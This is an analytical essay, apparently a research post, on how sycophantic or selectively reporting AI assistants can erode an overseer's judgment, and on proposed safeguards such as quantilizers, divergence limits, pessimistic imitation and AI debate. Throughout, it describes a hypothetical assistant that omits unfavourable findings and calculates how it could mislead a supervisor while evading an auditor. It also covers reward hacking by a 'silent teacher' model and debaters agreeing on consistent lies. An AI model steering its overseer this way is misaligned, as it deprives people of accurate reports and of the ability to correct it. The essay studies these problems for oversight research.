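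This is a change in how people judged the conflict, not in how they would judge the next answer. Their higher ratings of the chatbot don't show that their standards changed, because they may have preferred supportive replies all along. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of agreement, since the other chatbot disapproved. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as support.

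In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a supportive reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The reply influenced both groups' judgment equally, so being told that it came from an AI didn't protect participants. They rated the reply more highly when they thought a person had written it, so such replies can evidently pass as something a person might say.

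Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, and found less effect on what people believed. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Afterward, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no less intellectually humble and no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one.

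Their preferences about whom to consult did change. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, the gap between how much they wanted advice from friends and family and how much they wanted it from the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions. These effects are small, but a similar change could matter for an overseer. The supervisor might judge each briefing as well as ever but ask her colleagues about the filter less often, so fewer of her mistakes would be discovered.

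A third team found that ordinary sycophantic advice improved people's decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants tasks such as forecasting the stock market, dividing money and updating beliefs. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot, which gave 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the chatbot moved the views of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected it to move people's views further apart.

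Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed much of this benefit but didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think even one-sided advice contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. That would help explain the contrast with the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose chatbots were given only the user's side of a quarrel and had few facts to add. The supervisor is more like someone forecasting the stock market, because her assistant has read a file that she hasn't. If her assistant is merely agreeable, its briefings may well do her more good than harm.

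### Chat logs from delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had become caught up in delusions. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy.

The participants had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or their families had. Many came from a support group, and others had featured in press stories. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study therefore can't show how common such cases are. It had no ordinary users for comparison, and chatbots affirm people so often in general that 80 per cent may not be unusual.

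It is also hard to say whether the chatbots changed these people or encouraged beliefs that were already forming. The logs contain some evidence of both. Messages in which a chatbot described itself as sentient were much more common in long conversations, but Moore and colleagues note that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use. Users can also keep spiralling after they come to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, as happened in two well-known cases mentioned by Chandra and colleagues.

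Most of the praise in these logs was presumably the kind people give each other. The chatbots' claims to be sentient, which made up about a fifth of their messages, are a stranger case. Any human overseer could truthfully claim to be conscious, so a limit based on what people say would allow these claims, even though they mean something else when a chatbot makes them.

### Whether better feedback would remove it

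Sycophancy may be just a training fault that developers can fix with better feedback, and there is some good evidence for this. If base models seldom give in to objections, later training must have taught models to do so, and different training might not. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead of for seeming correct, it gave better answers and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic answers by showing the Claude 2 scoring program an opening exchange in which the user asked for the truth.

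Commercial pressure towards sycophancy may also be weaker than people fear. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one over the neutral and challenging ones. Both results would make sense if people want some agreement but not too much. In that case, the market would stop chatbots from becoming extremely sycophantic without making them neutral.

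But better feedback requires someone who knows more than the supervisor. Wen and colleagues could reward correctness because several readers without a time limit had already settled the reading questions, and an average of 34 tests checked each program. Nobody has a verified answer to whether a particular town's filter is safe, which is why the supervisor needs briefings.

Even a perfect scorer can only choose from the answers a model produces. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, then had an ideal scorer, which always ranked truthful answers above sycophantic ones, pick the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about a quarter of the time, compared with about three quarters when the Claude 2 scorer chose.

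Fixing one kind of sycophancy may also leave others in place. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three kinds of sycophancy that look very similar in text. A program that read only the text, which is all that raters see, could identify the kind 57.8 per cent of the time, but the model's internal activity distinguished them perfectly. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, mixing in ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful advice, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. After the GPT-4o episode, Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix.

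My reading of this would be too gloomy if it covered every kind of mistake.

Developers can penalise false agreement directly when they can check an answer later, as with arithmetic or code. Doing so is hardest when the overseer's judgment is the only standard available.

### When approval becomes training data

If agreeable answers change how people judge, feedback training could become a loop:

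1. A model gives agreeable answers.
2. People rate those answers more highly than they deserve.
3. Developers train the next model on the ratings, and it becomes more agreeable.
4. People who use the new model become easier to please, or less able to notice its mistakes.
5. Their changed ratings train the model after that.

Researchers have observed the first three steps. The GPT-4o update is the clearest case in a real product, although OpenAI changed several things at once and can't be sure how much the ratings contributed. Williams and colleagues repeated these steps over many rounds. Their models became steadily more extreme even though the simulated users' rating rules stayed the same, so a loop can do a lot of damage before anyone's judgment changes.

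The evidence for the fourth step is much weaker. Cheng and colleagues showed that one conversation can change what people think about a quarrel, but they didn't test how those people would rate a new set of answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had participants rate their chatbot after every conversation. If agreement made people easier to please, the sycophantic chatbot's helpfulness ratings should have risen. They were higher than the other chatbots' from the start, but over three weeks only participants' feeling of being understood increased.

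None of these studies observed the fifth step. To test it, researchers could assign people to an agreeable or a neutral chatbot for several months, then ask both groups to compare the same unfamiliar answers without telling them who or what wrote each one. If the groups chose differently, the researchers could train one model on each group's choices and see whether the models differed too.

A faster version of the loop needs no retraining, because a chatbot's next reply depends on the conversation so far. One of the people Moore and colleagues studied asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot claimed this had caused "emergent behavior". The user had selected text they approved of, which shaped the chatbot's later replies, and those replies encouraged the user to continue.

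Limiting an assistant to what its overseer might say would not reliably break either version of the loop, because the overseer might also offer praise and agreement, and those are enough to keep it going. The limit could also loosen over time if the supervisor picks up her assistant's habit of opening with good news, as it loosens when the assistant's phrasing ends up in her files.

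## Limiting how far the AI departs from the overseer's habits

Restricting the AI to actions the overseer would also take can't reliably stop sycophancy, so the obvious next step is to limit how much more often than the overseer it may take each one. Designers can set this limit as low as they like, and researchers have proved results about some versions of it. How well the limit protects the overseer's judgment depends on how designers measure the AI's departure from her habits, and on whether the limit applies to one action or to a year of them.

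### Measuring the departure

The simplest measure is the probability ratio, which is the AI's probability of taking an action divided by the overseer's. For the assistant that passed nearly every complaint to the manager, the ratios are:

| Next action | Overseer | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise and explain | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Offer a refund | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Pass the complaint to a manager | 0.01 | 0.90 | 90 |

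There are two common ways to turn these ratios into one number. The infinite-order Rényi divergence, D∞, is the logarithm of the largest ratio. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, weighting each action by how often the AI takes it:

D∞ = ln max [P(a | h, AI) / P(a | h, overseer)]

KL = Σ P(a | h, AI) · ln [P(a | h, AI) / P(a | h, overseer)]

Here D∞ is ln 90, or 4.5 nats, and KL is about 3.8 nats. An exact copy of the overseer would have zero for both.

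Both numbers belong to a family of measures, the Rényi divergences, whose order runs from zero to infinity. KL has order 1, and the largest ratio corresponds to order infinity. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that the divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a limit on the largest ratio also limits KL. The measure of order zero, which *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) defines, depends only on which actions the AI uses. The complaints assistant uses every action the overseer uses, so its order-zero divergence is 0, as it would be for an exact copy of the overseer.

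The overseer never deletes complaints, so if the assistant deleted even one in a million, the ratio would have zero in its denominator and both D∞ and KL would be infinite. When there are finitely many actions, staying within the overseer's support guarantees that both are finite, but they could still be in the millions.

### Sampling from the overseer's better actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an AI called a quantilizer that keeps the largest ratio small. It works like this:

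1. Take the actions the overseer might choose, with her probability for each.
2. Rank them by a score, such as predicted approval.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of her probability.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to her probabilities.

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer writing briefings would pick at random from the best tenth of the briefings the supervisor might have written. With q = 1, it would imitate her. As q approaches zero, it would always pick the highest-scoring briefing in her support, so the support limit would be the only remaining constraint.

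The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let D(a) be the overseer's probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's, and c(a) the harm the action does, which is never negative. Discarding the other actions makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, and therefore

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the overseer's, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it, so it also covers influence that nobody has noticed. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm this way.

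The bound is weak, however, if the overseer's own habits carry a substantial risk of corrupting her judgment. The supervisor who opened one briefing in ten with highlights had about a 26 per cent chance of corrupting her own judgment over 300 briefings. An AI that could at most double the probability of any sequence of briefings might still have a 52 per cent chance of corrupting her judgment.

The requirement that harm is never negative also matters. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into the score the AI sees and a part hidden from it. The guarantee holds if the value of the hidden part has an upper limit. Without that limit it fails, because very good actions can cancel out very bad ones in the overseer's average. For example, when the supervisor listed options herself, the average push towards either one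 was zero. Ten times that average is also zero, yet an assistant could still steer her by choosing the order.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, using recordings of people playing them. One was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Systems trained only to maximise their score exploited loopholes in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, about a hopping robot. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. Carey had only 380 recordings for pinball, and a quantilizer can only approximate a distribution it learns from samples.

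Designers can build a rough quantilizer by having a language model write many drafts and keeping the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this gains little, because a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the model must write about a thousand drafts to get one in the top thousandth.

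### From one action to many

If the limit applies to each action separately, the ratios multiply. An AI that may make each action up to 1/q times as likely as it is for the overseer can make a sequence of T actions up to (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.1 and a hundred briefings, the limit guarantees only that harm will be at most 10¹⁰⁰ times the overseer's, which is too weak to be useful.

Departures from the overseer's habits can compound quickly, even in a single conversation. Picking the best of twelve drafts, much as researchers did at each turn in the political persuasion experiments, makes any one reply at most twelve times as likely as it would be without selection. Over seven replies, it can make a whole conversation about 36 million times as likely.

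To keep the ratio for a hundred actions below 10, designers would have to keep each action's ratio below about 1.023 on average. At that limit, if the supervisor took an action half the time, the AI could take it about 51 per cent of the time. Designers could instead apply the limit to the whole sequence and let the AI choose which actions depart most from the supervisor's habits. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

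Kosoy's softer version of the support assumption is a limit of this kind. If an overseer working alone loses long-run value very slowly, an AI whose Rényi divergence from her is small enough can't lose it much faster. This version allows for an overseer who isn't perfectly safe and for corruption that happens gradually. Kosoy later stated the bound in terms of probabilities. If the overseer's own policy would lead to corruption with probability ε, an AI that quantilizes with fraction φ corrupts her with probability at most ε/φ. If ε is one in a million and φ is one in a thousand, the risk is at most one in a thousand.

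Limiting how far the AI departs from the overseer's habits works well against rare disasters, but only if the limit is on D∞, the log of the largest ratio between the AI's and the overseer's probabilities of doing the same thing. Suppose the overseer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some disaster over a year. If D∞ for the year is at most 10 nats, the AI can make the disaster at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, which is a 2.2 per cent chance. If only KL is at most 10 nats, the AI can cause the disaster with probability 76 per cent. KL is an average, so the AI can stay within the limit by causing the disaster most of the time and behaving just like the overseer the rest of the time.

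### The price of a slanted briefing

Selective emphasis corrupts the overseer's judgment through many small choices of a kind the overseer makes all the time. A limit on how far the AI departs from the overseer's habits therefore has to be set differently than it would be to prevent a rare disaster.

In the water filter example, two findings arrive before each briefing and the assistant reports one. If the filter is useless, both findings point the same way in about 52 of 100 rounds, so the assistant has no real choice. Together, these rounds move a naive reader's log-odds about 8.1 toward the truth. In the other 48 rounds, the findings disagree. Suppose the supervisor would pick one at random in these rounds, so that her choices would cancel out on average.

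An assistant that always picks the favourable finding doubles the probability of that choice from 0.5 to 1. Each time, it departs from the overseer's habits by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which adds up to about 33 nats over the 48 rounds.

If designers allow a total departure of 10 nats over all hundred briefings, the assistant could be fully biased for about 14 rounds, until it reaches the limit, and then choose at random. The reader would still favour the truth by about 10 to 1. The assistant does much better by picking the favourable finding 81 per cent of the time in all 48 rounds. This also uses 10 nats, but the reader ends up favouring the falsehood by about 50 to 1.

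A mild bias is cheap because its cost grows with the square of its size, while its effect grows only in proportion. If the assistant picks the favourable finding with probability ½ + δ, then for small δ:

- each disagreeing round costs about 2δ² nats
- each one shifts the reader's log-odds by 2δ · ln 1.5 on average, because favourable findings add ln 1.5 and unfavourable ones subtract it

With a budget b spread over N disagreeing rounds, 2δ²N = b, so δ = √(b/2N). The total shift is N · 2δ · ln 1.5, which simplifies to

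shift ≈ ln 1.5 · √(2bN).

For b = 10 and N = 48, this gives 12.6. The exact figure is 12.1, since a large bias costs a little more than 2δ². Exact results for other budgets are:

| Budget for 100 briefings | Favourable finding chosen when the two disagree | Naive reader's average position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 50% | 3,300 to 1 for the truth |
| 1 nat | 60% | 63 to 1 for the truth |
| 3 nats | 67% | 4 to 1 for the truth |
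| 4.3 nats | 71% | even odds |
| 10 nats | 81% | 50 to 1 for the falsehood |
| 20 nats | 92% | 3,900 to 1 for the falsehood |
| 33 nats | 100% | 85,000 to 1 for the falsehood |

Unlike the support limit, a numerical limit can therefore leave the reader fairly sure of the truth, as a budget of 1 nat does. But the budget has to be very small, and the first few nats cause the most damage.

Limiting the largest ratio instead of KL helps less than one might expect. If no whole sequence of choices may be more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as under the supervisor's random picking, the assistant can still choose from the most favourable 1 in 22,000 of the sequences she might have produced. These contain about 38 favourable findings in the 48 disagreeing rounds, and the reader ends up favouring the falsehood by about 23 to 1. The quantilizer's guarantee allows this because it only limits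 the chance of a wrong lean to 22,000 times the chance under random picking. That chance is nearly 2 per cent, so the limit is far above 1 and rules nothing out. To keep the chance of a wrong lean below 10 per cent, the ratio for all hundred briefings would have to stay below about 5.

If the AI has a lifetime budget that never renews, the evidence eventually outweighs the shift the AI can cause. The shift grows only with the square root of the number of briefings, while the evidence from briefings where the findings agree grows in proportion to that number. With a budget of 10 nats, the evidence would outweigh the shift after about 230 briefings, although the supervisor might have approved the filter by then. If the AI instead has a fixed allowance for each briefing, the evidence may never outweigh the shift. An allowance of 0.043 nats per briefing would look tiny in a report on the AI's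 training, but it is enough to keep a naive reader at even odds indefinitely.

A very small budget would also make the assistant much less useful, because KL counts harmless differences too. Suppose the supervisor has ten equally common ways of saying that a sample passed, and the assistant always uses the clearest. Each use adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so five such sentences would use up a budget of 10 nats without misleading anyone. The biased assistant can use the same 10 nats entirely for choosing findings.

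### Catching the assistant by its record

The KL divergence also measures how easy the AI is to detect. An auditor may have a record of choices and want to know whether the AI or the overseer made them. Each choice shifts the log-odds that it was the AI by the logarithm of a ratio, the AI's probability of making that choice divided by the overseer's. If the AI did make the choices, the KL divergence is the expected total shift.

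An assistant that has departed from the supervisor's habits by 10 nats in total should therefore give the auditor odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the supervisor didn't make the choices. No single choice looks odd, but the assistant picks the favourable finding in about 39 of the 48 rounds with a disagreement, and someone picking at random would do so 39 or more times only about once in 130,000 tries.

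One thing the auditor needs for this is the findings that the assistant left out, because they show which rounds involved a choice. The briefings alone would contain about 55 favourable findings and 45 unfavourable ones, which would not be unusual for a working filter.

An auditor also needs accurate knowledge of the supervisor's own habits. If she tends to pick the favourable finding 70 per cent of the time, an assistant that picks it 81 per cent of the time leaves only about 1.5 nats of evidence, or odds of about 5 to 1. An auditor with a few dozen examples of her work can't reliably tell 70 per cent from 50 per cent, so might not know which rate to compare the assistant against.

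Even with a good auditor, the assistant can still influence the reader. If it keeps its total below 3 nats, the auditor's odds will typically stay below about 20 to 1, and many auditors wouldn't accuse anyone at those odds. In the table, 3 nats is enough to reduce the reader's odds on the truth from 3,300 to 1 to about 4 to 1. She wouldn't believe anything false, but she would have learned almost nothing from a hundred briefings.

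### When the habits have to be learned

The arithmetic so far assumes that designers know the overseer's exact probabilities, but in practice they have to estimate them. Chatbot developers usually treat the base model as an imitation of people, and penalise KL divergence from it when they train for reward. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping an AI close to such an imitation doesn't keep it close to the people being imitated.

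Part of the problem is that an AI can stay close to an imitation of the supervisor and still do things the supervisor never would. Suppose the supervisor never deletes a complaint, but the imitation gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand. The supervisor's divergence from the imitation is only 0.001 nats, which is excellent by the usual standard. An AI that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the supervisor, because it sometimes deletes complaints. Even an AI that deletes a given complaint with probability one diverges from the imitation by only 6.9 nats.

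Training makes this sort of error likely because it strongly penalises an imitation for giving a low probability to something people did, but only weakly for giving a little probability to things they would never do. In unfamiliar situations, a good imitation's predictions of what people would do should also be uncertain, and an AI that maximises reward can exploit that uncertainty.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives simpler ones more weight. Once something unprecedented and easy to describe happens, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator within a fixed limit. That limit depends on the length of the program needed to describe the goal, the event and the target reward, but not on how long the AI acts or how safely the people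 behaved.

The proof pairs every hypothesis with a variant that predicts the same behaviour until the new event occurs, then predicts that people will start maximising the AI's reward. Evidence from before the event can't favour the original over the variant. The variant's program is only slightly longer, so the imitator has to give it some weight. If it is 100 bits longer, it has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the original. An AI can therefore behave as the variants predict with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 69 nats, however long it acts.

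More training data barely helps, because simple new events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A lifetime limit on the AI's departure from the overseer's habits would stop the AI if it were set well below what the switch requires, but choosing the clearest wording for five sentences can use up 10 nats of that limit.

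### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for something similar in a real language model. They trained an AI to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the base version of the language model Mixtral playing the student. Another program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The teacher's total KL divergence from base Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per episode of 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

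The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then usually said nothing too, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher could stay silent reliably and also switch to single spacing, which left room for more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it used nearly the whole allowance on going silent and only partly succeeded.

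Most of the KL divergence from the base model came in the first few replies. Once the conversation contained several silences, the base model was also likely to produce more, so continuing added almost no KL. Under the same limit on total KL, longer conversations were at least as silent as short ones, even though their average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL instead of the average per token.

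They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who stays silent after a student apologises for bothering them. If they are right, the silent teacher stayed within 10 nats of the imitation but was more than 10 nats from real people. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's in about 85 per cent of comparisons, and to the 20-nat teacher's in about 89 per cent.

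The experiment is small, and a silent teacher isn't a disaster. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are usually simple. They also discarded one of their four 10-nat teachers because it hadn't learned to get much reward. But the experiment shows that a long departure can use up little more of the allowed divergence than a short one.

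This makes the table of budgets look optimistic. The table assumes that the supervisor tosses a fair coin each time, whatever the earlier briefings contained, so every biased choice uses up some of the assistant's budget. An imitation that reads the earlier briefings would probably assign a higher probability to slanted ones after a few, so later biased choices would use much less of the budget than the first few. The same would be true of a real supervisor who drafts each briefing by revising the last.

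### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitation with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose that under one hypothesis the supervisor opens with a plain list 80 per cent of the time and with highlights 20 per cent, and under another the figures are 95 and 5. The pessimistic imitator opens with the plain list 80 per cent of the time and with highlights 5 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent of the time, it asks her what to do, much as Kosoy's agent delegates to its advisor.

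If the true hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so the ratios designers calculate are at least as large as the true ones. An AI within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, and would not do anything she would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

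The true hypothesis stays in the set with high probability as long as it was on the original list and the rule for dropping hypotheses is cautious enough. Requests for help also become rarer, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. This guarantee is fairly loose, since it would allow an imitator that still asked for help on about one in a hundred decisions after making a million.

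Nobody has yet built one for a real language model. The ideal version requires an impossible amount of computation, and Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate it is an open question. Taking the lowest probability from several different models might be a start, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same hypothesis.

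Even a perfect version would fix only the errors in the imitation. The table of budgets already assumes that designers know the supervisor's habits exactly, so an assistant held to 10 nats by a pessimistic imitator could still produce the 50-to-1 result if the imitator had learned those habits well. Asking for help wouldn't prevent this, because the imitator asks only when it is unsure what she would do, and it would be quite sure that she might report either finding.

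### Other ways to measure distance

Some other measures, such as total variation distance, are worse than KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event, so a limit of 0.01 allows the AI to take an action 1 per cent of the time even if the overseer would never take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions that maximise the AI's reward become more likely, and those are the ones designers were worried about.

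*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence, which is the probability ratio averaged over the AI's actions, minus 1. It penalises large ratios much more heavily than KL does, because it averages the ratios instead of their logarithms. For the complaints assistant, the chi-squared divergence is about 80.

They assume that the reward the AI sees, such as predicted approval, has a correlation r with the true reward when the overseer acts. If both gains are measured in standard deviations of the overseer's results, they prove that

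true gain ≥ (1/r) · [visible gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

A quantilizer that picks from the best tenth has a chi-squared divergence of 9. If the supervisor's approval scores follow a bell curve, this selection raises them by about 1.75 standard deviations. The theorem then guarantees that true quality rises by about half a standard deviation if its correlation with approval is 0.9, but guarantees no improvement if the correlation is 0.8. Even this modest selection is therefore provably safe only when approval is a very good guide to true quality. The theorem also treats both rewards as fixed. If the supervisor's judgment can change, the theorem applies only when the description of each situation includes her state of mind.

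Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the AI and the overseer end up in each situation, rather than their action probabilities, because small changes in actions can add up to large changes in the situations that result. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the AI's reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The AI learned to give slightly less insulin than the standard policy each time, which hardly changed its action probabilities but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

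In this simulation, limiting the difference in situations improved on the standard policy and brought the results close to those of an AI trained on patients' true health, while limiting the difference in actions brought no improvement. The pattern was similar in a simulated pandemic. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no limit on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in general.

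For a chatbot that gives a single reply, limits on actions and limits on situations are the same, so only the choice of formula matters. In this setting, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the usual KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs with KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between actions and situations to matter more as developers train systems over long conversations.

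An assistant that writes a hundred briefings is a good candidate for this approach. The 10-nat bias amounts to only 0.1 nats per briefing, but it leaves the supervisor believing a falsehood at odds of about 50 to 1. If the assistant chose findings at random, she would become that sure of it less than one time in 500. A limit on situations could detect this if her beliefs counted as part of the situation. To calculate it, designers would have to train a second program to distinguish her usual states of mind from the ones the assistant produces, which requires some way of observing her states of mind.

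They would also need to decide which changes in her beliefs are bad, because a measure of distance doesn't show whether her beliefs moved towards the truth or away from it. An assistant that included both findings in every briefing would move her average log-odds another 8.1 towards the truth, about two thirds as far as the biased assistant moves them towards the falsehood. A limit on how far her beliefs may depart from their usual course would restrict both assistants.

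## Ways to protect judgment when ordinary actions can shift it

Kosoy hoped that a form of debate would protect an advisor from one-sided argument. Debate lets the AI choose its words freely but gives a second AI a reason to answer them. Other proposals have no opposing AI and instead train the AI so that it gains nothing by changing its overseer.

### Rewarding a second AI for answering the first

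Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AIs by having them argue in front of a human judge:

1. Two AIs see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One AI's gain is the other's loss.

In AI debate, both AIs may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say researchers have to test for each kind of question.

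In theory, a debate can settle questions that the judge could not check alone. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and how many of them lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

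### A file with three findings

Suppose the file on the water filter contains three independent findings, and the supervisor starts at even odds:

| Finding | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| The filter removed bacteria in March | 3 to 1 in its favour |
| The flow rate stayed normal | 2 to 1 in its favour |
| Lead passed through it in April | 12 to 1 against it |

The steering assistant reports the March result and the flow rate, which leaves the supervisor's odds at 6 to 1 in favour of the filter. If a critic earns a reward when the supervisor rejects a bad filter's defence, it cites the lead, and her odds become 2 to 1 against, the same as if she had read the whole file. The steering assistant then gains nothing by omitting the lead, and if it can choose its own answer, it does better to call the filter unsafe from the start.

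This works only if the critic knows about the lead and can prove it. It also fails if the two AIs share an interest. If the designers reward both AIs when the supervisor enjoys the exchange, and she enjoys good news, the critic will leave out the lead too and her odds will stay at 6 to 1. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both AIs for being honest, but warned that the AIs could then agree on consistent lies, because the designers have no independent test of honesty.

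The supervisor must also understand the critic. If she doesn't follow the chemistry and treats the lead result as only 4 to 1 against the filter, she ends up at 3 to 2 in favour and approves it, although she has now seen every finding.

Debate is also less useful when the evidence consists of many small findings. Suppose the critic adds one finding to each of the hundred briefings about a useless filter in the earlier example. If there are two findings to choose from each time, the reader always sees both, and a naive reader ends up with odds of about 11 million to 1 that the filter is useless. If there are ten, the steering assistant nearly always has a favourable finding to show and the critic nearly always has an unfavourable one. These cancel out, and after a hundred briefings her odds are only 1.6 to 1. The critic has kept her from wrongly becoming confident that the filter works, but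 she has learned almost nothing about whether it does.

Irving and colleagues suggest having one AI summarise the evidence and letting a second AI challenge any part of the summary. Here, the summary could be that 40 per cent of all findings were favourable, and the second AI could dispute this by pointing to a month with a wrong count. Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly when the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general.

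In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could make several correct claims that were misleading together. The rules required the opponent to pick one claim to attack, but none of them was false. So Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round, asking which answer the claims as a whole supported, to let the opponent attack the selection of claims.

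### Debating with true pixels

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the debaters could select evidence but not falsify it. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the programs took turns revealing.

An overseer might ask an assistant to state its conclusion before their exchange begins. In one experiment, a judge shown six random pixels from an image of a digit identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest program and a lying one chose the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest program 88.9 per cent of the time. The honest program won only 74.4 per cent of games when the liar could change its answer during the game.

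The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let the programs reveal only inked pixels, so an honest program couldn't prove that a 5 wasn't an 8 by showing the blank space where the 8 would have had a line. A critic of the briefings would have the same problem if it could cite test results but couldn't point out that nobody had tested for lead.

### What human judges do

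Experiments with people usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used scientific and technological topics that few people know about.

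| Study and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate helped partly by protecting correct beliefs. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies. Among sceptical judges, debate's lead over consultancy was only 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

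The debate judges in the 2026 study improved a lot but were still right only slightly more often than chance. Groups did better when the researchers combined members' separate votes and gave more weight to confident judges. Group discussion after the debate added nothing, so a committee overseeing an AI might do better to vote before discussing the case.

Consultancy is also an easy format to beat, because its AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, and real assistants are usually right more often than that. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. A supervisor with a mostly reliable assistant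 may therefore gain little from a critic on average, but still need one for the cases where the assistant is wrong.

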